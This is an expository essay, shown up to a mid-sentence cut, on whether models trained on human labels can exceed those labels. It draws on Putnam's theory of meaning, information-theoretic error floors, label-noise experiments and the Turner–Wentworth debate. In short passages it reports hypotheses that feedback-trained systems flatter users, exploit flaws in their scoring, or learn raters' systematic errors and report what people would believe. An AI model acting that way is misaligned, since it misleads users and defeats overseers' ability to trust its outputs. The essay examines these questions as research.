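# Can a model trained on human labels learn more than the labels mean?

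## What it means to learn more than the labels say

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from examples paired with answers. Spam filters, speech recognisers and credit scores are typical uses. The examples are called inputs and the answers are called labels. An annotator, usually a person but sometimes a model, assigns the labels. Training adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Engineers build the function so they can run it on inputs that nobody has labelled.

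Suppose someone measures the caps of six mushrooms and labels those of 3, 4 and 5 centimetres "edible" and those of 8, 9 and 11 centimetres "poisonous". A learner has to fit a single cut-off, above which it outputs "poisonous" and below which it outputs "edible". Any cut-off between 5 and 8 reproduces all six labels, so the labels do not settle the choice. A common kind of learner takes the midpoint, 6.5, and therefore classifies a seventh mushroom with a 7-centimetre cap as "poisonous". Large modern systems fit billions of numbers instead of one, but their answers also depend on both the labels and the learner's tendencies, such as choosing the midpoint. Those tendencies belong to its prior structure, meaning everything a learner brings besides labels: regularities in the inputs, its architecture, and whatever it learned in earlier training.

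The main example in *The New Associationism* (2026), a paper on the lessons of deep learning, is a set of images labelled by people, but labels can also come from other sources. A bank that wants a program to spot risky borrowers can label its old files with a loan officer's opinion or with the record of who stopped paying. The dispute about the limits of what a model can learn mostly concerns labels like the officer's opinion, which record a person's judgement.

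### The plain claim

People often say that a model trained on human labels can at best approach the meaning that people put into them. In *Reverse Supervision at Scale*, Makrehchi (2025) writes this idea as an equation in which machine learning equals an algorithm plus human-encoded data. The algorithm supplies capacity and a bias towards some functions over others, and the data supplies the meaning. Each labelled example shows a little of what the labeller wants, and a model trained on sloppy labels reproduces the sloppiness. Makrehchi also considers whether a fast enough computer could search for good labels by itself, and concludes that people would still have to provide a first trusted set.

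Zhao (2026) teaches much the same thing in *What Models Learn from Annotation*, a pair of lectures at Brandeis University, which describes models as learning "decision boundaries induced by labels". A decision boundary is the point where the output changes, like the 6.5 centimetres above. One of Zhao's examples is a program that sorts text by sentiment. Its annotators rely on words such as "great" and "terrible" and label sarcasm inconsistently, so the program learns to rely heavily on single words and handles sarcasm poorly. Zhao sees this more as fidelity to the annotation than as a failure of the model, and argues that a model can't learn what its annotators can't see.

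Practitioners tend to treat it as settled that labels limit what a model can learn. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026), a study of how to match known software vulnerabilities to methods of attack, states that label quality "sets a hard ceiling on any supervised model" and bases its choice of label source on that claim. In *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, Florian Jaton draws on 30 months inside AI teams to argue that algorithms mostly retrieve what people have already supplied and defined.

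There is a decent argument for the plain claim. Training minimises an average penalty, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label, f the function and ℓ a measure of how far the function's output is from the label. The expression does not include the truth about xᵢ. If two worlds had the same mushrooms, measurements and labels, but the annotator was right in one and wrong in the other, training would return the same function in both. If that function does better than the labels in one of those worlds, the improvement comes from prior structure that happens to match the truth there. The plain claim assumes that this rarely happens, or never by much.

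### The mark, the rule and the target

Whether the bet is a good one depends on what "meaning" refers to, and a set of mushroom labels shows how unclear that can be. *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes a widely used dataset that pairs the physical characteristics of mushrooms with the label "edible" or "poisonous". Its makers took the labels from an Audubon Society field guide. To be cautious, they grouped mushrooms of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones, and nobody recorded which mushrooms these were.

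A mushroom from that group is labelled "poisonous". The labelling rule, the criterion the annotators actually applied, is something like "the experts call it poisonous or do not know". The intended target, the property they were trying to name, is whether the mushroom would harm a person who ate it. If the mushroom is harmless, its label follows the rule but is wrong about the intended target.

A typist who occasionally hits the wrong key also produces false labels, but these errors are random. They fall on mushrooms regardless of their features, so they cancel out over many examples. The cautious treatment of unknown species is a systematic error because it recurs on the same sort of mushroom every time. A model can learn it as though it were part of the subject, and this can leave an error floor, meaning a remaining error about the target that more data does not remove.

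Survey researchers have long had equations for this, and Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, carry them over to machine learning. Write Y for the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t. Then

Y = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

where μⱼ is the true label and the other three terms are errors. The first, βⱼ, belongs to the item: the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" is hard for everyone, since the talker could be the bird or the cage. The second, ρᵢ, belongs to the annotator. In an illustration by Chew and colleagues, two people judge whether vitamin D deficiency raises the risk of fractures; one answers "true" on both occasions and the other "false" on both, because only one of them knows medicine. The last term is situational, as when a tired annotator gets a fact about Venus right in one session and wrong in the next. Average over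 many annotators and many occasions and the situational term shrinks away, assuming it leans in no direction. The annotator terms shrink to whatever bias the annotators share. The item term does not shrink at all, because it is the same in every label the item receives.

### Gold

The equation includes a true label, μⱼ, which can differ from what every annotator writes down. This assumes that all competent speakers can be wrong to call something gold. Hilary Putnam gave the classic argument for this in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He considers a piece of metal, X, that a modern laboratory can distinguish from gold but nobody in Archimedes' day could. Archimedes would have called X gold. Putnam holds that he would have been wrong even by the standard of his own word, because the Greek word covered the same stuff then that "gold" covers now. On the rival view, the word meant whatever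 passed the tests of the time, so X really was gold to the Greeks.

Putnam replies by imagining that Archimedes watches an experiment on X. When melted, X might separate into two metals, or it might vaporise at an unexpected temperature. Archimedes could see, without any modern theory, that X behaves differently from the rest of what he calls gold, and he would start to doubt that it was gold even though it looks like gold. People who point to a sample and say "this is gold" intend the word to cover whatever shares the underlying nature of the normal samples, and finding out what does may take any amount of science. Putnam calls the familiar features a stereotype. Lecture notes on Putnam from the University of Washington give the example of yellowness, which helps people find gold but is not part of the definition.

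Labelling a set of examples is rather like pointing at many samples in this way. The labelling rule corresponds to the stereotype, and the target corresponds to the underlying nature. So a target can go beyond the rule even when every annotator applies the rule correctly. Annotators can also have a target without being able to recognise it. Putnam observes that most people who wear gold rings cannot test gold and rely on the few who can. He could not tell an elm from a beech, but he still meant elms by "elm".

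The argument does not apply to every label. Putnam notes that jade turned out to be two minerals with quite different chemistry. Some diseases have a single underlying cause, while others are just a cluster of symptoms. Where there is no hidden structure, surface features determine whether the label applies, so there is much less for the labelling rule to miss. Many labels in machine learning are like this or even more subjective. Whether a remark is hateful may have a different true answer for each annotator, and Chew and colleagues extend their model to allow for that. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) argues that models can infer race or emotional profile only because annotators first imposed a simple category on something far more complex. If there is no truth beyond the annotators' judgement, "more accurate than the annotators" has no clear meaning.

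Archimedes also intended to pick out a kind of stuff, whereas a trained network has no such intention. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, discuss this difference using an invented credit-scoring system. Its programmer, Pat, goes through old bank files and marks the defaulters "high risk", but mistakenly gives the same mark to three people, A, B and C, who repaid. It is unclear whether Pat has trained the system on the property of being high risk or on the property of being either high risk or one of A, B and C. The output might mean whatever the marked cases have in common, or it might mean what Pat intended by the marks. Cappelen and Dever do not think that the network's inner workings can settle this. They propose choosing the interpretation that gives the system's users the most knowledge.

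Archimedes could mean gold and still put X on the wrong pile. Putnam's argument shows that there can be something beyond the labelling rule for a model to get right. It is a separate, empirical question whether a model can get it right when its labels come from people who get it wrong.

### Three ways to learn more

The most modest way for a model to exceed its labels is to identify the same target more accurately than any annotator. Cappelen and Dever imagine a cancer detector that starts from human labels and then keeps adjusting its categories as new cases come in. In one version, some of the original labels were wrong and the detector has corrected them. Everyone still agrees on what cancer is, and the doctors could in principle have caught the mistakes by looking again.

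A model might also track something that the annotators cannot judge. If Archimedes had polled every goldsmith in Syracuse about X, all of them would have said it was gold, and they would have said the same after a second look. A device that put X in a separate pile would be right even though every label was wrong. It would also be hard to believe, because the goldsmiths would have no test of their own to check it. How hard it is to believe such a device depends on who the annotators are. A crowd worker may be unable to judge something that a specialist can, and then the remedy is to ask the specialist.

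Finally, a model might acquire a target that nobody specified. In a second version of the story, "cancer" proves to lump together distinct conditions, and the detector has come to track a medically sounder category. In a third, it has come to track a pattern of blood chemistry that interests no one. These two cases could look much alike at first, because in both the detector disagrees with its labels and someone has to find out whether what it detects matters.

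How much the plain claim rules out depends on what "meaning" refers to. If it refers to the marks themselves, the claim is false, because a model can classify a new mushroom that nobody marked. If it refers to the target the annotators intended, the claim rules out only the third sort of gain, since a model that "at best approaches" that target could still come far closer to it than they did. The claim rules out more if "meaning" refers to the labelling rule, as in the version Zhao teaches, in which a model learns regularities in annotation decisions. On that version, a model cannot track what its annotators cannot judge. It cannot make the first sort of gain either, except that it could shed random error, which is not part of the rule, and so beat each individual annotator. That version partly allows the third sort of gain. A classifier that flags African American Vernacular English as toxic,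 one of Zhao's cases, has acquired a target that probably nobody chose. But people who hold this version would not expect a model to acquire a better target that way.

### Who decides what is true

To tell whether a model has beaten its annotators, someone has to score it against a standard, which the field calls ground truth. Högberg and colleagues argue that people construct ground truth through a chain of choices about where and when to observe, which features to record, which categories to allow, and who assigns them. A catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if another image showed the same spot without it, so some fresh craters were probably labelled "not fresh" because no earlier image existed. The makers of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, shrank the images from 128 by 128 pixels to 28 by 28 because computers in the 1990s were weak,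 and classifiers trained on it still cannot take the original images. In another Martian project, a model sorted terrain into 14 types with 74% accuracy. Its makers merged the types into five and trained a new model, which reached 92%. Because the categories had changed, the 18-point gain is not evidence that the second model had learned more about Mars.

Högberg and colleagues conclude from such cases that no ground truth is an objective truth, and that neither more data nor better experts would change this, since experts disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings. Their examples support the slightly weaker claim that people construct the labels, but that labels for mushrooms and craters, at least, can still be wrong. They ask whether the treatment of the unknown mushrooms introduced errors, and they speak of "genuinely fresh" craters with the wrong label. Both remarks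 presuppose a fact that the dataset missed.

It is hard to show that a model has surpassed human judgement when the same annotators label both the training set and the test set, because the model loses marks wherever it is right and they are wrong. The usual solution is to score or select models with trusted labels, which people take as correct and which come from a better source than the training labels, such as a panel of specialists, a laboratory test or a record of what happened later. Trusted labels are also constructed, so a report that a model outdid its annotators always means that it did so according to somebody else's labels, and it helps to know whose.

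When a model is said to have learned more than its labels mean, we can ask what it gained, in which of the three senses, and by whose standard. We can also ask where the gain came from: random errors that cancelled out, prior structure, a second source of labels, or some signal from the world that no annotator produced. Finally, we can ask what people still had to supply, which might be the categories, the choice of inputs, a few trusted labels, or only the decision about which of several regularities they wanted.

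## The formal argument that human labels set a floor on error

A mathematical version of the claim uses information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to measure how much a signal reduces uncertainty. According to this argument, labels pass on only part of the truth about the intended target, and a model learns about the target only from its labels. If that is right, every set of imperfect labels leaves an error floor that neither a larger model nor more labels can remove.

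### Why processing cannot add information

The unit of information is the bit, which is what someone gains from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. The entropy of a quantity A, written H(A), measures how uncertain A is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely outcomes has an entropy of 2 bits. H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, for someone who knows B. The mutual information of A and B is the difference between the two:

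I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

It is zero if B has nothing to do with A, and it equals H(A) if B settles A completely.

Suppose a caller gives her name over a bad telephone line and a clerk types what he hears. The name affects the typed entry only through the sound. Information theorists write such a chain as A → B → C, meaning that C is of no further use in working out A for someone who already knows B. The data-processing inequality then holds:

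I(A; C) ≤ I(A; B)

The entry cannot contain more information about the name than the sound did. The proof is short, because there are two ways to add up the information that B and C jointly hold about A:

I(A; B) + I(A; C | B) = I(A; C) + I(A; B | C)

The second term on the left is zero, because C adds nothing for someone who knows B. The second term on the right cannot be negative. Removing both leaves the inequality.

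The inequality does not include the clerk's skill. A clerk who knows which surnames are common will make fewer mistakes than one who does not, even though he receives no more information about the caller. So the inequality limits information, but accuracy also depends on what the clerk already knew.

In machine learning, A is the intended target Y*, B is the label S and C is the trained model θ. If the model depends on the target only through the labels, then I(Y*; θ) ≤ I(Y*; S).

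### Four moths and two labels

A reserve has equal numbers of four species of moth (ash, birch, cherry and damson), so naming a moth's species takes 2 bits. The annotators cannot tell the species apart, but they can see that ash and birch moths are large and that cherry and damson moths are small. They label each moth "large" or "small", which supplies 1 bit. A program that receives only this label can do no better than guess between the two species of that size, and it will be right half the time. A bigger program or more labelled moths would not help.

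Suppose the program now has photographs. Each species has its own wing pattern, which the annotators ignored, and the photographs fall into four clearly separate clusters. The program can therefore sort the moths into the four correct groups before it has any labels. The labels then show which two groups are the large ones, but not which large group is the ash moth or which small group is the cherry moth. Each of these is a choice between two options, so the program is 2 bits short. There are 24 ways to attach four names to four groups, which is 4.58 bits of uncertainty. The size labels rule out all but four of those ways, which supplies 2.58 bits.

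If the program guesses the missing names, it will still be right half the time on average, but either every ash and birch moth will get the right name or none will. An entomologist can then correct every name in the collection by naming one large moth and one small one. Without the photographs, the entomologist would have to answer a separate question about every moth.

The second program's answer depends on the photograph as well as the label, and the photograph depends on the species. The chain from species to label to answer therefore does not describe this program, so its result does not violate the data-processing inequality.

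The annotators could also have supplied more than 1 bit each. In *On the informativeness of supervision signals* (2023), Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues contrast hard labels, which give only the closest class, with soft labels, which also give an object's relation to other classes. Soft labels carry more information and cost more to collect. If the annotators had written "large, and slightly more likely ash than birch", and their guesses about the species were right only slightly more often than chance, the program could have averaged the guesses over each cluster and recovered both missing names.

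### The Human-Bounded Intelligence theorem

The most ambitious attempt to turn the inequality into a general limit is a February 2026 preprint, *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*. Rodriguez Dominguez (2026) argues that any learner whose knowledge of its target comes from people has a permanent error floor, and calls this limit Human-Bounded Intelligence.

In the formal set-up, an input X has a true answer Y* = f*(X), where f* is an unknown function. People supply a signal S, which may be a label, a ranking, a demonstration or a piece of text, and which depends on X and Y* with some randomness. Where the answers are numbers, Rodriguez Dominguez offers this breakdown as an illustration:

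S = Y* + ε + b(X) + (q(Y*) − Y*)

The term ε is random error, or noise that averages to zero. The term b(X) is preference distortion, as when raters like long answers. The function q is semantic compression. People have fewer words than there are distinctions to draw, so they give different true answers the same label, as the annotators did with ash and birch moths. Distortion and compression are both systematic errors.

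Training picks the function that best fits S. What matters is how well the function fits Y*, and the measure for that is excess risk: the function's average loss against Y*, minus the lowest average loss that any available function achieves. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The human channel dominates the learner. All the information about Y* available in training arrives through S, and no auxiliary signal adds any.
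- Training succeeds perfectly in the limit, so that the learner ends up with a function that fits the human signal as well as possible.
- The functions that best fit the human signal are not the ones that best fit the target. Let γ be the smallest excess risk among the functions that best fit the signal. Then γ > 0.

The conclusion is that, as the number of examples grows without limit, the learner's excess risk never settles below γ.

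The proof is that training converges on a function that fits the signal best, and every such function has an excess risk of at least γ, so the learner does too. This is valid, but the third assumption already contains the floor. The proof doesn't use the first assumption, about dominance, and the theorem would also hold if the signal came from a miscalibrated thermometer.

The case therefore depends on six further arguments, with which Rodriguez Dominguez tries to derive the gap from different branches of mathematics. The arguments from operator theory and from PAC-Bayes theory, a way of bounding a learner's error on new data, again assume a gap. The argument from category theory concerns two tasks that people's concepts merge into one. If the tasks have different values, a predictor limited to people's concepts must be wrong about at least one of them by at least half the difference.

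Another argument concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's answers and training pushes it towards answers they would rate highly. The claimed result is that if the bias in the ratings differs between policies (ways of choosing answers), the trained system must be strictly worse than the best one. This is false as stated. Suppose a system can give two answers, worth 1 and 0, and raters overvalue the better one by 0.1. The bias differs between the answers, but training on the ratings still picks the better one.

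The information-theoretic argument applies the data-processing inequality to the chain Y* → S → θ, which shows that the model can have no more than I(Y*; S) bits about each item. By a standard result about compression, keeping the average error down to D requires at least R(D) bits about each item, and R(D) rises as D falls. The model's error therefore cannot fall below the level at which R(D) equals I(Y*; S).

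To test the formula on the moths, suppose the annotators swap "large" and "small" for a random 30% of them, and the program has to report only a moth's size. Each label now carries 0.12 bits instead of 1, and the formula gives an error floor of 30%. But a program with the photographs can take the majority label in each cluster, and with enough moths it will get every moth's size right, so the true floor is zero.

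The same thing happens with the numerical breakdown of S. If the penalty is the squared difference, as is common, the best-fitting function returns the average signal for each input, and ε averages to zero. Noise then adds nothing to the floor in the limit, although Rodriguez Dominguez describes the floor as the sum of noise, distortion and compression. Distortion and compression do not simply add up either, because a distortion can cancel part of a compression.

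### Adding a second channel

Rodriguez Dominguez thinks the floor applies only while people are the main source of information about the target. An auxiliary channel, such as running a program to see whether it works or looking up a fact, can supply information that S left out. Someone with both signals knows at least as much about Y* as someone with only S. The floor falls if the new signal is informative enough, and disappears if that signal determines Y* completely. A model that only generates more labels in the style of the human ones can reduce variance, but it keeps their distortions.

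This part of the theory is sound, and it fits the case of the entomologist in the moth example. The experiments support it less than the preprint claims. Each one combines a score based on human judgement with an auxiliary score and measures how often the combined score ranks the better of two answers first, which guessing would do half the time.

The first experiment used real human preferences between pairs of answers and three small language models. BERT-tiny, the smallest, reached an accuracy of 0.458 with half the weight on each score, against 0.399 with the human signal alone. Across models and weights, the best mixtures beat the human signal alone by 0.007 to 0.059. When Rodriguez Dominguez flipped 40% of the human labels, BERT-tiny's accuracy fell only to 0.389 with the human signal alone and was 0.462 with the mixture. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 16,000 examples raised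 RoBERTa-base's accuracy with the human signal alone from 0.349 to 0.457.

Every accuracy in this experiment is below 0.5. Barring ties, reversing all of a model's choices would have given a higher accuracy, so the figures are hardly evidence of a limit on what people's preferences contain. For two of the three models, accuracy on the human signal alone was still rising at the largest training size, so the results don't show error levelling off at a floor. At 8,000 examples, the human signal alone beat the mixture for all three models, which does not fit the statement that the mixture matched or exceeded it at every scale.

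The second experiment used artificial data with a known true reward, so Rodriguez Dominguez could measure directly how far the learned reward was from it. The third used GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model, wrote solutions, and each pair contained one correct and one incorrect solution. The auxiliary score was 1 if a solution's final answer matched the answer key and 0 otherwise.

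| Weight on the human score | Artificial data: accuracy | Artificial data: distance from the true reward | GSM8K: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.510 | 0.329 | 1.000 |
| 0.25 | 0.513 | 0.534 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.510 | 1.172 | 0.983 |
| 0.75 | 0.502 | 2.797 | 0.868 |
| 1 | 0.493 | 5.197 | 0.696 |

On the artificial data, the distance from the true reward grows about sixteenfold with the weight on the human score, as the theory predicts. Accuracy hardly changes and is close to chance even when the human score has no weight. On GSM8K, the perfect result at the top of the column follows from the design, because the auxiliary score is the answer key and the test measures agreement with that key. The human score alone gets 0.696, which is consistent with a floor, but the experiment did not vary the amount of data or the size of the model, so it cannot distinguish a floor from a scorer that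 needed more training.

The last experiment, on the programming problems of HumanEval, paired a working program with a broken one. The human channel was a learned model of style, and the auxiliary channel recorded whether a program passed its tests. Style alone scored 0.481, the tests alone scored 1.000, and an equal mixture of the two scored 0.481. Rodriguez Dominguez attributes the mixture's low score to the way the two scores were rescaled before mixing, which removed the effect of the test results. That explanation may well be right. The test results contained complete information about which program worked, but the method of combining the scores discarded it. Mutual information measures what a learner could extract from its signals, and a learner may extract much less in practice.

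### A floor and a ceiling from one capacity

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, reaches a similar conclusion by treating the person who gives feedback as a communication channel with two stages. In the first, what the person truly wants becomes an internal judgement. In the second, the judgement becomes an observable signal, such as a rating. Each stage can pass on a limited number of bits, and by the data-processing inequality, the two together can pass on no more than the stage with the lower limit. The channel's capacity, C, is that lower limit averaged over the contexts in which people give feedback.

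The lower bound comes from Fano's inequality, a result about guessing: someone who is still very uncertain which of M options is the right one must often guess wrong. For ordinary classification, with C in bits, the bound is

error ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

and it counts as zero when the right-hand side is negative. With 1,024 equally likely classes and 1 bit of feedback, at least 80% of answers must be wrong. The number of training examples does not appear, so Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot get below the bound. A more complex set of human values, with a larger M, needs a channel of higher capacity.

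For the moths without photographs, the formula gives a floor of 1 − (1 + 1)/2 = 0, although the true error is 50%. The original form of Fano's inequality is a little tighter and gives about 19%. These bounds are therefore most informative when there are many more classes than the feedback can distinguish.

The upper bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory. A learner's expected error is at most its error on the training data plus a penalty, √((KL + log(1/δ)) / 2m), where m is the number of examples, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and KL measures how far training has moved the learner from a starting distribution chosen before it had any data. Cao shows that the average value of KL is at most mC plus three other terms, where C is the same capacity as in the lower bound, now measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each).

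More data cannot bring the penalty below √(C/2), because the limit on KL and the divisor both grow in proportion to m. Once the channel carries about 2.9 bits per item, the ceiling reaches 100% error and no longer rules out any error rate.

Cao suggests that the model may explain why systems trained on feedback flatter their users or exploit flaws in their scoring. Once a learner has extracted all the useful signal the feedback can carry, further training can only fit regularities of the feedback itself, such as raters' fondness for agreement. The paper is theoretical and includes no test of this explanation.

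The floor in Cao's proof depends on two assumptions. The first is that the target is independent of the context, so a learner can infer nothing about what people want from the situation. This is like the moth example without the photographs. The second is that each training example has its own independently drawn target, so a learner can infer nothing from a thousand of one person's ratings about what that person will want next time. If the person's wishes are stable, a thousand 1-bit ratings could provide far more than 1 bit of information about them.

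### Meaning without context

There is a setting in which the premise does hold. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, ask how often a listener can recover what a speaker meant from the words alone, without the situation in which the speaker used them. A builder who shouts "Slab!" may mean that he wants someone to bring him a slab, and the word alone does not settle this. They divide the uncertainty that an utterance leaves about its meaning into two parts:

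H(meaning | utterance) = H(meaning | utterance, context) + I(meaning; context | utterance)

The first part of the uncertainty remains even for a listener who was there. The context would have resolved the second part. Fano's inequality then limits how often any method can recover the right meaning. The limit applies even to a perfect learner with unlimited text, because anything a program computes from an utterance depends on the meaning only through that utterance.

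Cheng and Cotterell first tested this on artificial languages, where they could set every quantity exactly. One family of languages had 10 meanings, 10 contexts and 15 symbols. Ten symbols each had one fixed meaning, and the other five changed meaning with the context. For example, symbol 11 meant 3 in context 2 and 4 in context 3. A listener could always recover the meaning from the symbol and the context together, but one of those five symbols without its context gave no information about the meaning. They built six such languages, ranging from one in which speakers used only the shifting symbols to one in which they used only the fixed ones, and trained small neural networks on 10,000 symbol-meaning pairs from each.

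No network exceeded the limit, and accuracy rose with the share of fixed symbols. The first result checks that the theorem and the code agree, since no method could exceed the limit except by luck in the test sample. The limit is again loose. When speakers use the fixed symbols 40% of the time, the best possible listener is right 46% of the time (every fixed symbol, plus a tenth of the others), but the theorem allows about 66%. The pattern was the same in a second family of languages, where meanings were points on a plane and listeners had to guess within a set distance of the intended point.

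The tests on real language are better evidence about pretrained models, which have already learned to predict large amounts of text or images. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when it is obvious from the situation, as in the question "have chewing gum?". Cheng and Cotterell took 904,996 subtitles from Chinese television, a fifth of which had dropped their pronoun, and trained small networks to recover the pronoun from the internal activations of six pretrained models. The simple rule of using the pronoun if there is one, and "I" otherwise, was right 85% of the time. The theoretical limit was about 93%. None of the six models did much better than the rule. All six also stayed below the limit in a test on descriptions of coloured chips.

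So pretraining on huge amounts of text did little to restore what a single subtitle leaves out, because knowing Mandarin well does not reveal who was offering gum to whom. But this limit depends on giving the model one isolated line. Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as part of the context, and a language model in ordinary use receives that conversation as input.

### What the premise leaves out

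In the subtitle test, the input itself lacks the necessary information. In supervised learning, the model usually has the input, such as a photograph or a patient's scan, and the question is whether the labels are enough for it to learn what to do with that input. Rodriguez Dominguez defines the true answer as a function of the input, so the input always determines the answer for anyone who knows the function, but a chain that runs from the answer to the label to the model leaves the input out.

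The inequality can be repaired by applying it to the function f* instead of to individual answers. For given inputs x₁, …, xₙ, and for a learner with no other source of information about f*,

I(f*; θ | x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ I(f*; S₁, …, Sₙ | x₁, …, xₙ)

This version is correct and much less restrictive. The right-hand side measures what all the labels jointly reveal about the function, so weak labels can add up. For the moths with photographs, this information comes to 2.58 bits out of 4.58, and after that more size labels won't help. The harm from the missing 2 bits depends on prior structure, because the photographs have reduced the problem to two names.

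Even the repaired version can fail if the model was pretrained, since it may have learned from a field guide that ash moths have striped wings before it was trained on these annotators' labels. Rodriguez Dominguez could reply that a field guide is also human supervision, and the preprint does count curated text as part of the human channel. But then the model is limited by everything people have written down, including instrument readings, rather than by what the people who labelled the moths knew, and it could still outdo them.

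One of the six arguments still holds after these objections. In the version Rodriguez Dominguez takes from causal inference, two different true answers for some inputs would lead people to give exactly the same labels. The two worlds with identical mushrooms and identical labels are such a case, and the argument holds however many examples the learner sees. But it guarantees errors only in the worst case, because a learner's prior structure may favour the actual world.

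This matters most for systematic error. Suppose birch moths have narrow pale wings that make them look smaller than they are, and the annotators label every one of them "small". A majority vote within the birch cluster then confirms the mistake, and a program that fits the labels perfectly will get the size of a quarter of all moths wrong, however many moths it is trained on. A program might still do better if it strongly favored one simple rule, such as a cut-off on wing length measured in the photograph, and kept to that rule even when it disagreed with the labels on birch moths. The second assumption of the Human-Bounded Intelligence theorem excludes this by requiring the learner to end up fitting the human signal as well as possible. With systematic errors of this kind, a model trained only on the labels can be more accurate than its annotators only if it fits their labels imperfectly.

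## Models trained on wrong labels and on weak chess players' games

With random errors, a model can fit its labels as well as possible and still be more accurate than they are. Suppose a careless typist labels a random 20% of the images of the digit 1 as "7". A typical classifier outputs a probability for each digit, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label. For images of 1, the average penalty is

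−0.8 log p(1) − 0.2 log p(7)

which is smallest when p(1) = 0.8 and p(7) = 0.2. The best-fitting model has therefore learned the typist's error rate. But engineers usually take only a classifier's most probable answer, and for these images that is "1" every time. The labels are 80% correct and the answers are 100% correct.

The calculation assumes that nothing in an image indicates whether the typist mislabelled it. It also assumes that the model has not memorised the training images, because it would then repeat their wrong labels.

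### When a majority is right

Groups of people benefit in the same way. Suppose five annotators answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least three of them are right is

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

So the majority is right 83.7% of the time, or about 98% with 25 such annotators. A model trained on everyone's labels can get much the same benefit without anyone counting votes, because it pools the labels of similar inputs.

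If each annotator is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy, to 32% for a majority of five. Voting also can't correct a mistake that all the annotators share. Suppose they all give the same wrong answer on 10% of inputs and are independently right 70% of the time on the rest. One annotator is then right 63% of the time and the majority of five 75%. Adding more annotators can't raise the majority's accuracy above 90%.

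### A hundred random labels for every clean one

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested how much random label error neural networks can tolerate. They added copies of correctly labelled images to the training data and gave the copies random labels. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added up to 100 randomly labelled copies of each image. Some random labels are correct by chance, so at that level an average of 11 of every 101 labels were right, against 10 for each wrong digit. A small convolutional network, a standard design for images, still classified 91% of the test images correctly.

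Harder images gave similar results at lower levels of noise. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a 101-layer network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels per clean one. On ImageNet, which has many more classes, an 18-layer network had the right class among its top five guesses 70% of the time with five random labels per clean one. Larger networks generally tolerated noise better than small ones.

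People's mistakes are rarely spread so evenly, so Rolnick and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST labels whose errors favoured particular wrong digits, with 20 noisy labels per clean one. The errors favoured digits that networks often confuse with the right one in one version, digits that networks rarely confuse with it in another, and randomly chosen digits in a third. In all three, accuracy stayed close to its level under even noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one, and then it fell sharply.

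Irrelevant images added to CIFAR-10 did less damage than mislabelled images from CIFAR-10 itself. Photographs from a related dataset, with random labels, did about half as much, and images of random pixels did no noticeable damage.

The networks needed a lot of data to overcome the noise. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, they needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random labels for every clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50, or about 510,000 labels in all. People also had to supply clean labels for the test images. Rolnick and colleagues trained each network at four learning rates and kept the best performer, so they may have used clean labels to choose the models as well as score them.

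### Do models learn their labellers' systematic errors?

In all these experiments the correct label was at least as common as any wrong one. AI alignment researchers Alex Turner and John Wentworth have disagreed about what this implies for systematic errors. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a model trained on their feedback will learn the errors too. At worst, a model trained to report facts would report whatever people would believe.

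Turner took the results of Rolnick and colleagues as evidence that training on wrong labels is not obviously disastrous. Labelling a large minority of 1s as "7" is a regular error that is easy to describe. If networks readily learned such errors, he argued, accuracy should fall noticeably as the error becomes more common, but it hardly changed until the wrong label was nearly as common as the right one. He also cited experiments in which strong language models outperformed the weaker models that had labelled their data. He accepted that labelling mistakes can still cause some problems.

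Wentworth replied that the network probably does learn the error, giving the wrong digit a probability that roughly matches its share of the labels. This does not show up in the score, which counts only the top answer. He read the graph as showing accuracy of nearly 90% when the correct label was slightly more common than the wrong one, and about 50% when they were equally common, as one would expect from a choice between two equally likely answers. He would expect accuracy near zero if the wrong label were more common. The human errors that matter are those where the most likely human answer is wrong, and the experiment did not include any.

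One objection to Wentworth's account is that accuracy on photographs fell as random noise increased, even though the correct label was always the most common. This is probably because there was too little data. When the correct label leads by 11 to 10, a network needs many examples to distinguish that lead from chance.

Turner also pointed out that a network's outputs have no built-in meaning. An output means "7" only because people read it that way, so a network that assigns 1s to it may just be following the annotators' usage. This is a good point about errors that cover a whole class. If annotators swapped "1" and "7" throughout, the network would still separate the digits, and renaming two outputs would fix everything. But renaming would not help with the birch moths. Annotators called them small because of their pale wings, so they share that label with moths that really are small.

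Wentworth seems right that the experiment shows networks can ignore errors when the correct label is still more common than any single wrong one. It provides little evidence about cases where a wrong label is the most common. The wrong labels in the experiment also depended only on an image's class, whereas people's systematic errors often depend on how the particular image looks.

### Estimating accuracy without the answers

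A simple majority gives every annotator one vote, which wastes information if some of them are much better than others. It might seem that nobody could identify the better ones without the true answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do it for errors in patients' records. The method has four steps:

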